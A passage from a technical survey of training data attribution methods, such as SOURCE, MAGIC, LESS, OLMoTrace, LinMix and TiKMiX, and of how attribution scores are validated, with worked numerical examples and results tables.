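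Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, which approximates this with a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, such as early, middle and late, and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. For a direction in parameter space with curvature σ, a segment of K steps with learning rate η multiplies an example's average gradient by

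(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

and each later segment multiplies the accumulated effect by e^(−ηKσ). With 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, a later segment leaves 0.005% of the effect in a direction with a curvature of 1, but 99% in one with a curvature of 0.001. SOURCE can therefore estimate how much of an example's effect survives when a model goes on to train on another dataset. Ordinary influence functions can't separate the two stages.

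With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with the damping term λ = 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 in this example. This formula gives users a principled way to set λ, which they would otherwise have to tune.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million parameters, using six checkpoints and three segments in most tests. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the effects of removing data better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. In two tests on networks trained only briefly on partly corrupted data, TracIn outperformed influence functions, and SOURCE outperformed both.

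*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each weight. Its algorithm works backwards through training and recreates the parameters at each step from a few saved states, so it doesn't have to store them all.

MAGIC also addresses a different question, which is how one particular model would have differed if it had trained on other data with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. Fixing these random choices removes the noise that affects leave-one-out. Across random removals of 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the true results on a small image classifier and on Gemma-2B, a language model. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the derivative they rely on describes only small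 changes.

The four-number model from the section on influence functions shows how these methods differ. It predicts θ for every input and is trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10. Suppose θ starts at 8 and training takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.5, which move θ to 6 and then 5. For a test value of 1, the loss is then ½(5 − 1)² = 8. How would this loss change if the 10 were left out of training?

| Method | Estimated change in test loss |
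|---|---|
| Influence function at the final parameters | −5.00 |
| TracIn | −4.25 |
| SOURCE with one segment | −1.90 |
| MAGIC | −2.50 |
| Retraining for the same two steps | −2.41 |

The influence function assumes that training has finished, but θ is still moving towards 4. TracIn ignores the fact that the second step halves the effect of the first. MAGIC accounts for this halving. The 10 raised θ by 0.25 in the first step, of which 0.125 remained, and by 0.5 in the second. Multiplying the total of 0.625 by the final test gradient of 4 gives 2.5. SOURCE makes the same kind of calculation with averages, which are crude when there are only two large steps.

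MAGIC is accurate but has two limitations. It works only if the output responds smoothly to the training weights, which many standard training procedures don't guarantee. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps is enough to fix this, but the method then can't score the data used in those steps. MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass for every test output, and each pass takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. The next table assumes 50,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

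| Method | Training runs | Single-example gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one random seed | 50,001 | None |
| Datamodels | 300,000, each on half the data | None |
| TRAK with 10 models | 10 | 510,000 |
| TracIn with 6 checkpoints | 1 | 306,000 |
| SOURCE with 6 checkpoints | 1 | 301,000, plus the curvature at each checkpoint |
| MAGIC | 1, plus computation equal to 3,000 to 5,000 more | None |

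For one test image, MAGIC is the fastest way to get accurate scores. It took 15 minutes on one GPU for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while TRAK and EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, were 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC is therefore well suited to explaining a single number, such as average performance on a task. *GUILD* (2026) uses it this way to score the recorded demonstrations used to train a system by imitation.

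*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to score training examples for many test outputs. One backward pass can compute the scores for a weighted mixture of outputs, so the method scores a few well-chosen mixtures and reconstructs each output's scores from the results. For 500 outputs, it kept 37% to 39% of MAGIC's accuracy with a tenth of the passes, and 50% to 55% with a fifth.

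### Errors in scores that follow training

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) examined why scores that follow a model through training go wrong. The most important mismatch between the formulas and actual training was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which carries part of each update over to later steps and scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Removing an example therefore also changes how strongly the model responds to later examples.

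They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining that left one example out of one update and replayed everything else. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates tested for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
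| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better every time, but relative gains can be misleading. The largest gain, 500%, was for an image network whose correlation rose from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to useless.

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because the linear approximation is less accurate for larger steps, and with the number of training steps left, because errors accumulate. In tests on small networks, the new formula almost perfectly ranked examples used in the same step near the end of training, at all three learning rates. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining and had a rank correlation of 0.83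 to 0.89 with the true error.

Users can therefore match the formula to their optimiser and trust scores more for examples seen late in training. Lowering the learning rate just to improve the scores makes less sense, since it would produce a different model from the one they wanted to explain. The study tested language models with at most about a billion parameters and didn't examine MAGIC.

### Choosing fine-tuning data

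These scores can also help choose training data. LESS, introduced by Xia, Malladi and colleagues in 2024, selects instruction examples for fine-tuning a language model on a particular task. It first trains the model briefly on a small sample. At several checkpoints, it compares each candidate's gradient, adjusted for the Adam optimiser and reduced to fewer dimensions by random projection, with the gradients of a few examples of the target task. It compares only the gradients' directions, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise rank too high. Fine-tuning on the top 5% of candidates often gave better results than using all of them.

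LESS chooses the data before the main training run. Other methods choose during training by drawing a large batch at each step and keeping only the best examples. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its estimated effect K steps later. A larger K captures more of the effect but adds more error, so the best K depended on the learning rate. On handwritten digits, it was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. In all four of their main tests, choosing during training with a small K matched or beat choosing in advance with scores from a complete run.

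In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions to make it better at summarising chats. At each step, they dropped the half of the batch whose gradients agreed least with those of the target task, judging each layer separately. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.31 to 5.11 on the target task. They compared this with training on everything, but not with dropping a random half, so part of the gain may come from training less on irrelevant data.

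### Matching text with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds training text that matches a model's answer word for word. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It looks for long, distinctive stretches of the answer that also occur in the training data, retrieves documents that contain them and ranks these by similarity to the whole conversation. It searches an index of trillions of tokens and returns results in a few seconds.

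OLMoTrace uses no gradients and trains no models. Like any overlap score, it finds text that supports an answer, but that text may not have caused the model to give the answer. The model might have learned a matching phrase from thousands of other pages, or composed it from common words. The tool's creators warn against interpreting its results as causes.

Exact matches are still useful for checking where a quotation appears or whether a model has repeated its training text. Bae and colleagues note another limit of similarity searches in general, which is that they cannot identify harmful examples. A mislabelled photo may look just like the test image, and a similarity search would rank it as highly as a correctly labelled one.

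### Software for large language models

Until 2026, several of the most accurate methods had no public code. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and Chang and colleagues' TrackStar. It can spread the work over several machines, and its developers used 16 GPUs to collect gradients from a model with 12 billion parameters. They generally recommend the method closest to MAGIC that the user's time and hardware allow. When there are many outputs to explain, they instead recommend storing the training gradients once and reusing them.

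Bergson can also explain behaviour that has no single correct answer. The user generates several responses, has another language model rate how strongly each shows the behaviour, and computes gradients weighted by those ratings. Researchers used this method to find the fine-tuning data behind emergent misalignment. Removing that data reduced the misbehaviour about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

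Liu and colleagues' dattri-LLM library collects gradients from an existing training program without requiring changes to the training loop. Using four GPUs, it can run simple gradient products and two kinds of influence function on models with up to 110 billion parameters. In its developers' tests, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It also includes the AdamW formula, which took less time on GPT-2 than Bergson's version of MAGIC and had a slightly higher correlation with retraining (0.845 compared with 0.833).

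Liu and colleagues measured speed and memory use on a 110-billion-parameter model with 512 training passages, but they checked accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear how reliable the scores are for larger models. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints from training, and the developers of Llama and Qwen publish only the final parameters. Outsiders can use the two methods on their own fine-tuning of these models, but not on the original training.

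## Giving credit to training tokens, groups and domains

The methods described so far mostly give one score to each training example. For a language model, an example may be a passage of several hundred tokens, only a few of which state the relevant fact, so a reader may want scores for single tokens. Someone deciding how much code to put in a training corpus instead needs a few scores for very large units.

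### Splitting a document's influence among its tokens

Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers. At each position t, such a layer multiplies an input vector aₜ by a matrix of weights W to produce an output vector hₜ. Every position uses the same weights, so the gradient of a document's loss L is a sum over positions:

∇L = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) aₜᵀ

The influence formula multiplies this gradient by the test gradient and the inverse curvature, which are the same for every position. The formula therefore splits into one term per token, and the token scores add up to the document's score.

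Suppose a layer has a single weight and a document has three tokens. The layer's inputs are 1, 2 and 0.5, and the gradients at its output are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying each token's input by its gradient gives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3. If the test gradient divided by the curvature is 2, the tokens score 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6, and the document scores their sum, 1.

Deleting the second token can also change the other tokens' scores, so the document's score may not rise to 1.4. The vector at each position contains information from earlier tokens, and the gradient there depends on errors in predicting later ones. If we deleted "Warsaw" from "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the inputs and errors in the rest of the document would change too. A token score therefore shows where the document's gradient comes from, but measuring the effect of deleting the token requires training on the edited document.

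### Tracing invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used token scores to find out why attribution methods miss the documents that taught a model a fact. Their benchmark, CATT, uses invented facts, so only the documents that state a fact could have taught it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of fact:

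- A made-up function returns the same answer for every input. The documents describe it in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The test question, such as "The output of f(67) is", uses a wording that never occurs in them.
- A made-up rule sorts objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to Birch and all others go to Cedar. The test questions use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

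Each dataset in the main experiments has 50 facts, with up to 50 documents per fact. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among a method's N highest-scoring documents. The table gives recall for the functions. Its last row shows recall after two changes to the scoring, explained below.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
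| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dot product with both changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Adding documents about each fact lowered recall for TRAK and EK-FAC, the methods that worked with one document per fact. Most other gradient methods did badly throughout. Repeating facts across documents may not fully explain the drop, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps about the same. The model was trained on each document 200 times with one document per fact, but only four times with 50, so each document probably had less effect.

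They also added a one-line distractor for every document about a function. A distractor copies the question's wording and contains the right answer but describes a different function. Average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06 for EK-FAC and from 0.36 to zero for TRAK. On the sorting rules, which had no distractors, EK-FAC was the best gradient method but had a recall of only 0.19.

BM25 scored 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on the sorting rules. The task was easy for BM25 because each question shares a function's name or a rule's properties with the right documents, but the gradient methods still failed to find them. BM25 also searched 5,000 documents in about six seconds, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler scores took 39 hours on one GPU.

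### Why averaging hides the evidence

A document's loss is normally the average over its tokens, so a few relevant tokens have little effect on the document's score. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which five carry the relevant fact and score 10 each. The other scores are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The five tokens raise the document's average by 0.21, but averages vary by about 0.13 by chance. If we average only the ten highest scores, this document gets about 7.4 and one without the fact gets about 4.3, a difference roughly ten times the chance variation of about 0.3.

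The usual loss, −ln p for a next token with probability p, makes the problem worse. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−ln[p/(1 − p)])

With the usual loss, the gradient of a token predicted with a probability of 0.99 is multiplied by 0.01, while that of a token with a probability of 0.2 is multiplied by 0.8. A model that has learned a fact well gives high probabilities to the tokens that state it, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the score. The same bias against confidently predicted examples affects influence functions and TRAK, but here it acts within a document.

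Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest token scores. For one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten scores raised recall to 0.30, the log-odds loss alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. But they didn't help everywhere, as TrackStar's recall with distractors was still only 0.13, and EK-FAC reached 0.55 on the sorting rules.

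The failure with distractors is partly due to their short length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a normal document about 240, so one high-scoring token raises a distractor's average score 20 times as much. When Yu and colleagues kept all the tokens, used the log-odds loss and summed the token scores instead of averaging them, recall with distractors was 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC.

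The log-odds loss also worked on an existing benchmark of facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, switching to log-odds and keeping only the top ten tokens increased it from 30% to 46%. Retraining gives stronger evidence than recall because it shows that the model depended on the removed documents. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six percentage points on this benchmark, so the change of loss is safer to adopt. The number of tokens to keep is also hard to choose when nobody knows the right documents.

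Token scores help find the evidence inside a long document. In a document about one sorting rule, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the two queues scored highest, and the document ranked 12th. But all the answers in CATT are single tokens, so it is unclear how well this works for long answers.

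### Training the model on its own output

Token scores don't have to come from the gradients of training documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* starts from a text that the model has written:

1. Make two copies of the model. Train one for ten steps to make the text more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. To protect what the model has already learned, take smaller steps for the parameters that matter most to the training data.
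2. Run both copies on the training data and record the probability of every token.
3. Score each training token by |ln p₊ − ln p₋|, where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities under the two copies.
4. Score each passage by the size of the difference between its average losses under the two copies.

The method therefore measures how the output affects the training data, and assumes the influence in the other direction is similar. The influence formula supports this assumption, because its value stays the same if we swap the training and test gradients.

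These token scores don't always add up to the passage's score. If one token's log-probability is higher by 2 under the first copy and another's is lower by 2, both tokens score 2, but the passage's loss is the same under both copies.

A small retraining experiment supports the ranking of passages. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model on old books, removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages for each of four generated texts, and trained it again. The loss on these texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a search based on text embeddings. They didn't test the tokens, and they acknowledge that the tokens' causal role is unverified. The method also takes a lot of compute, because explaining each output requires two passes over the training data.

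### Influence that changes during training

A single score also doesn't show when a token or example mattered. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures influence at many checkpoints during training. At each one, the method samples many sets of parameters close to the model's own and records every token's loss under each set. If the losses on two tokens tend to rise and fall together, giving one token more weight in training should also lower the loss on the other, so the influence score is the covariance of the two losses with its sign reversed. Computing it doesn't require a Hessian, and scoring tokens takes no more computation than scoring whole texts.

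This measure can change sharply when a model learns something new. Suppose a share π of the sampled models have learned a new distinction and the rest haven't. The covariance of losses i and j then includes the term

π(1 − π) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

where Δ is the difference in average loss between the two kinds of model. If the new distinction lowers both losses by 2, the term is 1 when π = 0.5 but only 0.36 when π = 0.9, so influence can peak in the middle of the change. If the distinction lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and the influence may change sign.

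Lee and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. An example about dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but did harm later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern over time. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when the scores predicted it would be.

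They then studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict each other very early in training, but soon had the opposite effect. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text also helped the model predict other tokens of this kind. This effect grew until about 30,000 steps, then declined. Earlier research had found that the model's mechanism for copying such patterns also peaks at about that point. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model, giving these tokens extra weight at different times. The copying mechanism formed faster when they added the weight just as it began to form than when they added it earlier.

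Scores taken from the final model can miss data that mattered early in training. TracIn instead adds up each example's contributions over the whole of training, so an example that contributes 3 early and −3 later gets a total of zero. That total may correctly describe the example's overall effect, but it doesn't show the example's role at each stage.

### Why group effects don't add up

The sum of the scores of a group's members can be far from the group's true effect. The four-number model from the section on influence functions is trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 and predicts their mean, 4. Removing 3 and 10 together lowers the prediction to 1.5, a shift of −2.5. The influence estimates are 0.25 for removing 3 and −1.5 for removing 10, which sum to −1.25, half the true shift.

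As with single numbers, the estimates ignore the change in curvature. Removing two of the four numbers removes half the curvature, so the true effect is the sum of the estimates, −1.25, divided by ½, or −2.5. For the mean of n numbers, the true effect of removing k of them is n/(n − k) times the sum of the estimates. The sum understates the effect by 1% when 10 of 1,000 numbers are removed, and by half when 500 are.

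More accurate scores for single examples wouldn't solve this. Removing 3 alone shifts the prediction by 0.33, and removing 10 alone shifts it by −2. These exact effects sum to −1.67, but removing both examples shifts the prediction by −2.5.

The sums can still rank groups correctly. Removing any two of the four numbers shifts the prediction by exactly twice the sum of their estimates, so the sums rank all six pairs correctly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that predicted effects correlated well with actual ones across many kinds of groups and several real datasets, although the errors were large. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general.

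Ranking groups by their summed estimates can fail if the groups remove different shares of the data that determine a parameter. Suppose a model predicts separate averages for two hospitals, one with 4 patients and one with 100. Removing three patients has 4 times the estimated effect at the small hospital but only 1.03 times at the large one. If the summed estimates are 1 for the small hospital's group and 2 for the large one's, the true effects are 4 and about 2.06, so the ranking is wrong.

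The ranking is often enough for choosing a subset to remove, as when Kowal and colleagues removed the fine-tuning examples that scored highest for a harmful trait. Dividing a payment among data suppliers also requires accurate estimates of the size of each supplier's effect. Koh and colleagues mention this use, along with checking whether a batch of data has distorted a model. For a few large groups, it may be practical to measure each group's effect directly by retraining without it.

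### Trading detail for speed

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) scores groups directly instead of scoring every example and adding up the results. This saves computation because the sum of a group's gradients is the gradient of its total loss, which software can compute without finding each example's gradient. Dividing 50,000 training images into groups of 100, for example, leaves only 500 gradients to store and compare with the test gradient.

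The drawback is that a group's score doesn't show which members are responsible for it. If one image in a group of 100 has a wrong label, removing the group also discards 99 good images. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* argues that this matters little in tasks such as pruning a dataset or finding noisy labels, which change the data in bulk. It reports similar accuracy with much less computation on small and medium-sized problems, but leaves a formal analysis of the lost accuracy to future work. With influence functions, scoring by group also leaves the error in the four-number example unchanged, because adding the gradients before scoring gives the same total as adding the individual scores.

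### LinMix and the choice of a training mixture

Developers of language models have to decide what share of the training data should come from each domain. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, treat this choice as an attribution problem. Their method trains many small models on different mixtures and uses the results to score the domains:

1. Set a cap on each domain's share, so that the large model won't have to read any text twice. In the main experiments, the cap was almost six times the domain's natural share.
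2. Put the domains in random order and fill each to its cap until the shares add up to 1. Reverse the order to make a second mixture, then repeat with new random orders.
3. Train a small model on each mixture and measure its performance on sample questions from the target benchmark.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts performance as Σₖ βₖπₖ, where πₖ is the share of domain k. Its coefficient βₖ, after subtracting the average coefficient, is the domain's score.
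5. For the large model, fill the domains to their caps again, starting with the highest score.

Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of code, news, recipes and sport, and each domain's cap is one half, so every mixture is half one domain and half another. Suppose also that performance is 3 for code with news, 2.5 for code with recipes or sport, 1.5 for news with recipes or sport, and 1 for recipes with sport. The linear model then fits perfectly, with coefficients of 4 for code, 2 for news, and 1 each for recipes and sport. Subtracting their average of 2 gives scores of 2, 0, −1 and −1. The best mixture is half code and half news.

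Filling domains to their caps makes their shares vary as much as possible, which helps separate their effects from chance. Two earlier methods, RegMix and OLMix, draw random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution centred near the corpus's natural proportions. With hundreds of domains, most of these mixtures either exceed a cap or stay so close to the natural proportions that small models trained on them perform almost alike. When mixtures were drawn this way for 288 domains and 1,024 small models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured performance never exceeded 0.39. Scores fitted to LinMix's mixtures with 30-million-parameter models predicted the results of 60- and 100-million-parameter models with a rank correlation of 0.95 or higher.

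LinMix is closely related to datamodels, with domains in place of training examples. If each example contributes the same amount regardless of the other training data, a domain's coefficient is the average score of its examples multiplied by the number of examples in a small model's training run. A domain with an average score may therefore contain both excellent and harmful texts. Splitting the corpus more finely can separate them, but estimating more coefficients takes more training runs.

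Baniecki and colleagues divided a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics, then into 288 combinations of topic and format, such as academic writing about science. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the chosen mixtures. The table gives the models' accuracy on school science questions (ARC) and on choosing how an everyday description continues (HellaSwag).

| Mixture | ARC, 24 domains | ARC, 288 domains | HellaSwag, 24 domains | HellaSwag, 288 domains |
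|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7% | 43.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| RegMix | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| OLMix | 48.6% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| LinMix | 51.0% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 61.5% |

With 24 domains, LinMix's advantage is small and could be due to chance, since each figure comes from one training run. On HellaSwag, the advantage also depended on adjusting the rule in step 5. Without the adjustment, the rule put nearly the whole budget into four topics, including health and food, and gave 54.3%, no better than the natural proportions. The adjusted rule, which produced the result in the table, assumes that additional text from the same domain helps less and less, so it spreads the budget over eight topics.

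With 288 domains, the gains are much larger. Baniecki and colleagues got 59.7% accuracy on HellaSwag using a linear model with mixtures from a tuned Dirichlet distribution, and LinMix's mixtures added another 1.8 percentage points. Most of the improvement over RegMix and OLMix therefore came from replacing their nonlinear models and search procedures with a linear model.

The method also worked for a model with 4 billion parameters and a corpus that included mathematics and 15 programming languages. When the target was a set of short programming tasks, the model solved 44.4% of them, compared with 30.4% for RegMix. On another programming test, which was not used to choose the mixture, it scored 28.0%, compared with 21.3% for RegMix.

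Training 1,024 small models for the 288 domains took about 720 GPU-hours, three times as much as training one model with 1 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the small models took about 1,330 GPU-hours and the final model 1,700. Developers can reuse the same small models for several targets, and their share of the total computation falls as the final model grows.

### Adjusting the mixture during training with TiKMiX

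LinMix chooses one mixture before training starts, whereas *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the mixture as the model learns, using a score called group influence. This is the influence formula with the summed gradient of a domain's examples in place of one example's gradient, and a validation loss in place of the test loss. Because the formula is linear in the examples' gradients, group influence equals the sum of the individual influences, although the paper presents it as an improvement on that sum because examples interact. It is faster to compute than adding up individual influences, since it needs only the summed gradient of each domain. Wang and colleagues measured the scores with 0.1 billion tokens and without training any small models.

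The simpler version, TiKMiX-D, chooses a mixture that increases the total benefit, spreads that benefit evenly over the validation tasks and keeps the data varied. No task may have a lower predicted benefit than under the previous mixture. A second version, TiKMiX-M, computes the influence of many complete mixtures and fits a tree-based model to the results.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text from 26 domains. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 43.9% for RegMix, 45.5% for TiKMiX-D and 45.9% for TiKMiX-M. Choosing the mixture with TiKMiX-D took about a fifth of the computation of RegMix, while TiKMiX-M took almost as much as RegMix. In a separate test of ten mixtures, total group influence correlated with average benchmark performance at 0.79.

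The domains' scores changed as training progressed, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' results for tokens and is a good reason to measure them more than once. TiKMiX can do this with little compute on the model being trained. LinMix relies on small models to predict what will help a large one, but its scores come from complete training runs, so they don't depend on an estimate of what a small change would do. Each method beat RegMix in its own tests, but the tests used different corpora and models, so they don't show which of the two chooses better mixtures.

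## Checking scores given to training data

To test training data scores directly, researchers have to retrain the model, so they do this mostly on small models or short fine-tuning runs and otherwise rely on less direct tests.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What researchers do | Training runs | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the top-scored data | Remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and compare with removing a random set of the same size | A few per behaviour | Tests only the top of the ranking |
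| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Train on many random subsets and correlate the outputs with the summed scores | Hundreds to thousands | Feasible only for small models |
| Recovering planted evidence | Count how many examples known to have taught something rank near the top | One or two | Planted data may be unusually easy or hard to find |
| Usefulness in a later task | Choose or filter data with the scores and measure the result | None to a few | The scores may be useful without being right about causes |

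The most direct way to check the scores is to retrain without the top-scored data, which can show that the pieces of text being scored were too large. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes how Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a 160-million-parameter model toxic. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The document scores combined credit for toxic passages with credit for common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during training instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, in models with up to a billion parameters.

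### How many runs the tests need

Random variation between training runs matters less when the test removes many examples. In the earlier leave-one-out example, measuring a change of 0.001 in the loss took 800 runs of each kind. If removing the top 50 examples changes the loss by 0.02, two runs of each kind give the same relative precision, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect's size.

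LDS checks the whole ranking. Each subset usually contains half of the training data, and researchers average the output over several training runs per subset. M subsets with R runs each require M × R runs, which can be reused for any number of test inputs and attribution methods. Bae and colleagues used up to 2,000 test inputs.

Random variation that remains in the averaged outputs pushes the measured correlation towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the formula for an ordinary correlation:

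measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. The table uses the paper's estimates of λ to show the highest correlation that perfect scores could reach.

| Model | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photos | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
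| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Even excellent scores could therefore have an LDS of only 0.4 on the image network with one run per subset. On GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.46 with five runs per subset, and removing the noise would raise this only to about 0.48. The remaining gap to a perfect LDS of 1 must come from errors in the scores or from training examples whose effects aren't additive.

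Researchers can estimate λ from two runs per subset and correct for it, instead of averaging over more runs. This reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. Using few subsets also biases a rank correlation towards zero, and averaging over more test inputs doesn't reduce this bias. With a correction for it, estimates from 32 subsets of the photo data were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96. The paper's 28,000 runs are public, so others can test new methods on the same three models without retraining them.

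Error bars don't reveal these biases. *dattri* (2024), which introduced a software library for data attribution, repeated LDS tests with five trained models and with five sets of subsets. The results varied little, except for methods that scored close to zero. But every repetition of a noisy test has the same downward bias, so consistent results can all be too low.

### Removing a pattern and looking for it

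*Under the Influence* tests whether influence functions find data that is known to matter, in four steps:

1. Find the sentences in a corpus that contain a particular grammatical pattern or mention the things a fact is about.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank training sentences by their influence on the first model's answers, and count how many of the top ten belong to the removed set.

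A grammar question is a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model is right if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The ranking uses each training sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the wrong one, which cancels much of the influence common to both.

The models use GPT-2's design. Those trained on 68 million, 130 million or 1.3 billion tokens have 125 million parameters, and the one trained on 5.6 billion tokens has 356 million. The study compared three approximations: TrackStar, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its last correction) and GradSim, which doesn't correct for curvature. Each searched a sample of about 5 million sentences. The table gives results for the largest model. The last three columns show the percentage of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set.

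| Pattern | Accuracy, whole corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

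K-FAC was best on every pattern. Many sentences outside the removed set were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. The rows aren't directly comparable, because a common pattern is easier to find than a rare one, and the "anymore" row is based on only 33 questions.

Facts were harder. The study used facts whose two entities, such as Paris and France, appeared together in at least ten sentences. The largest model got 18.8% of 601 such facts right, and a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 right. Removing the relevant sentences lowered these figures only to 15.1% and 17.3%. TrackStar was the best method, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences for the first model, and 26% for the second, were among those removed.

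Training randomness may explain part of this. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts went from right to wrong after the removal, but 158 went from wrong to right. The researchers suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, also removed a competing answer to questions about other capitals. However, the two models also saw their data in different orders, and the study trained only one pair. Two runs on identical data would also disagree about some facts, with roughly equal numbers changing in each direction. Some of the 261 changes may therefore have had little to do with the removed sentences, in which case no method could have scored well on those facts.

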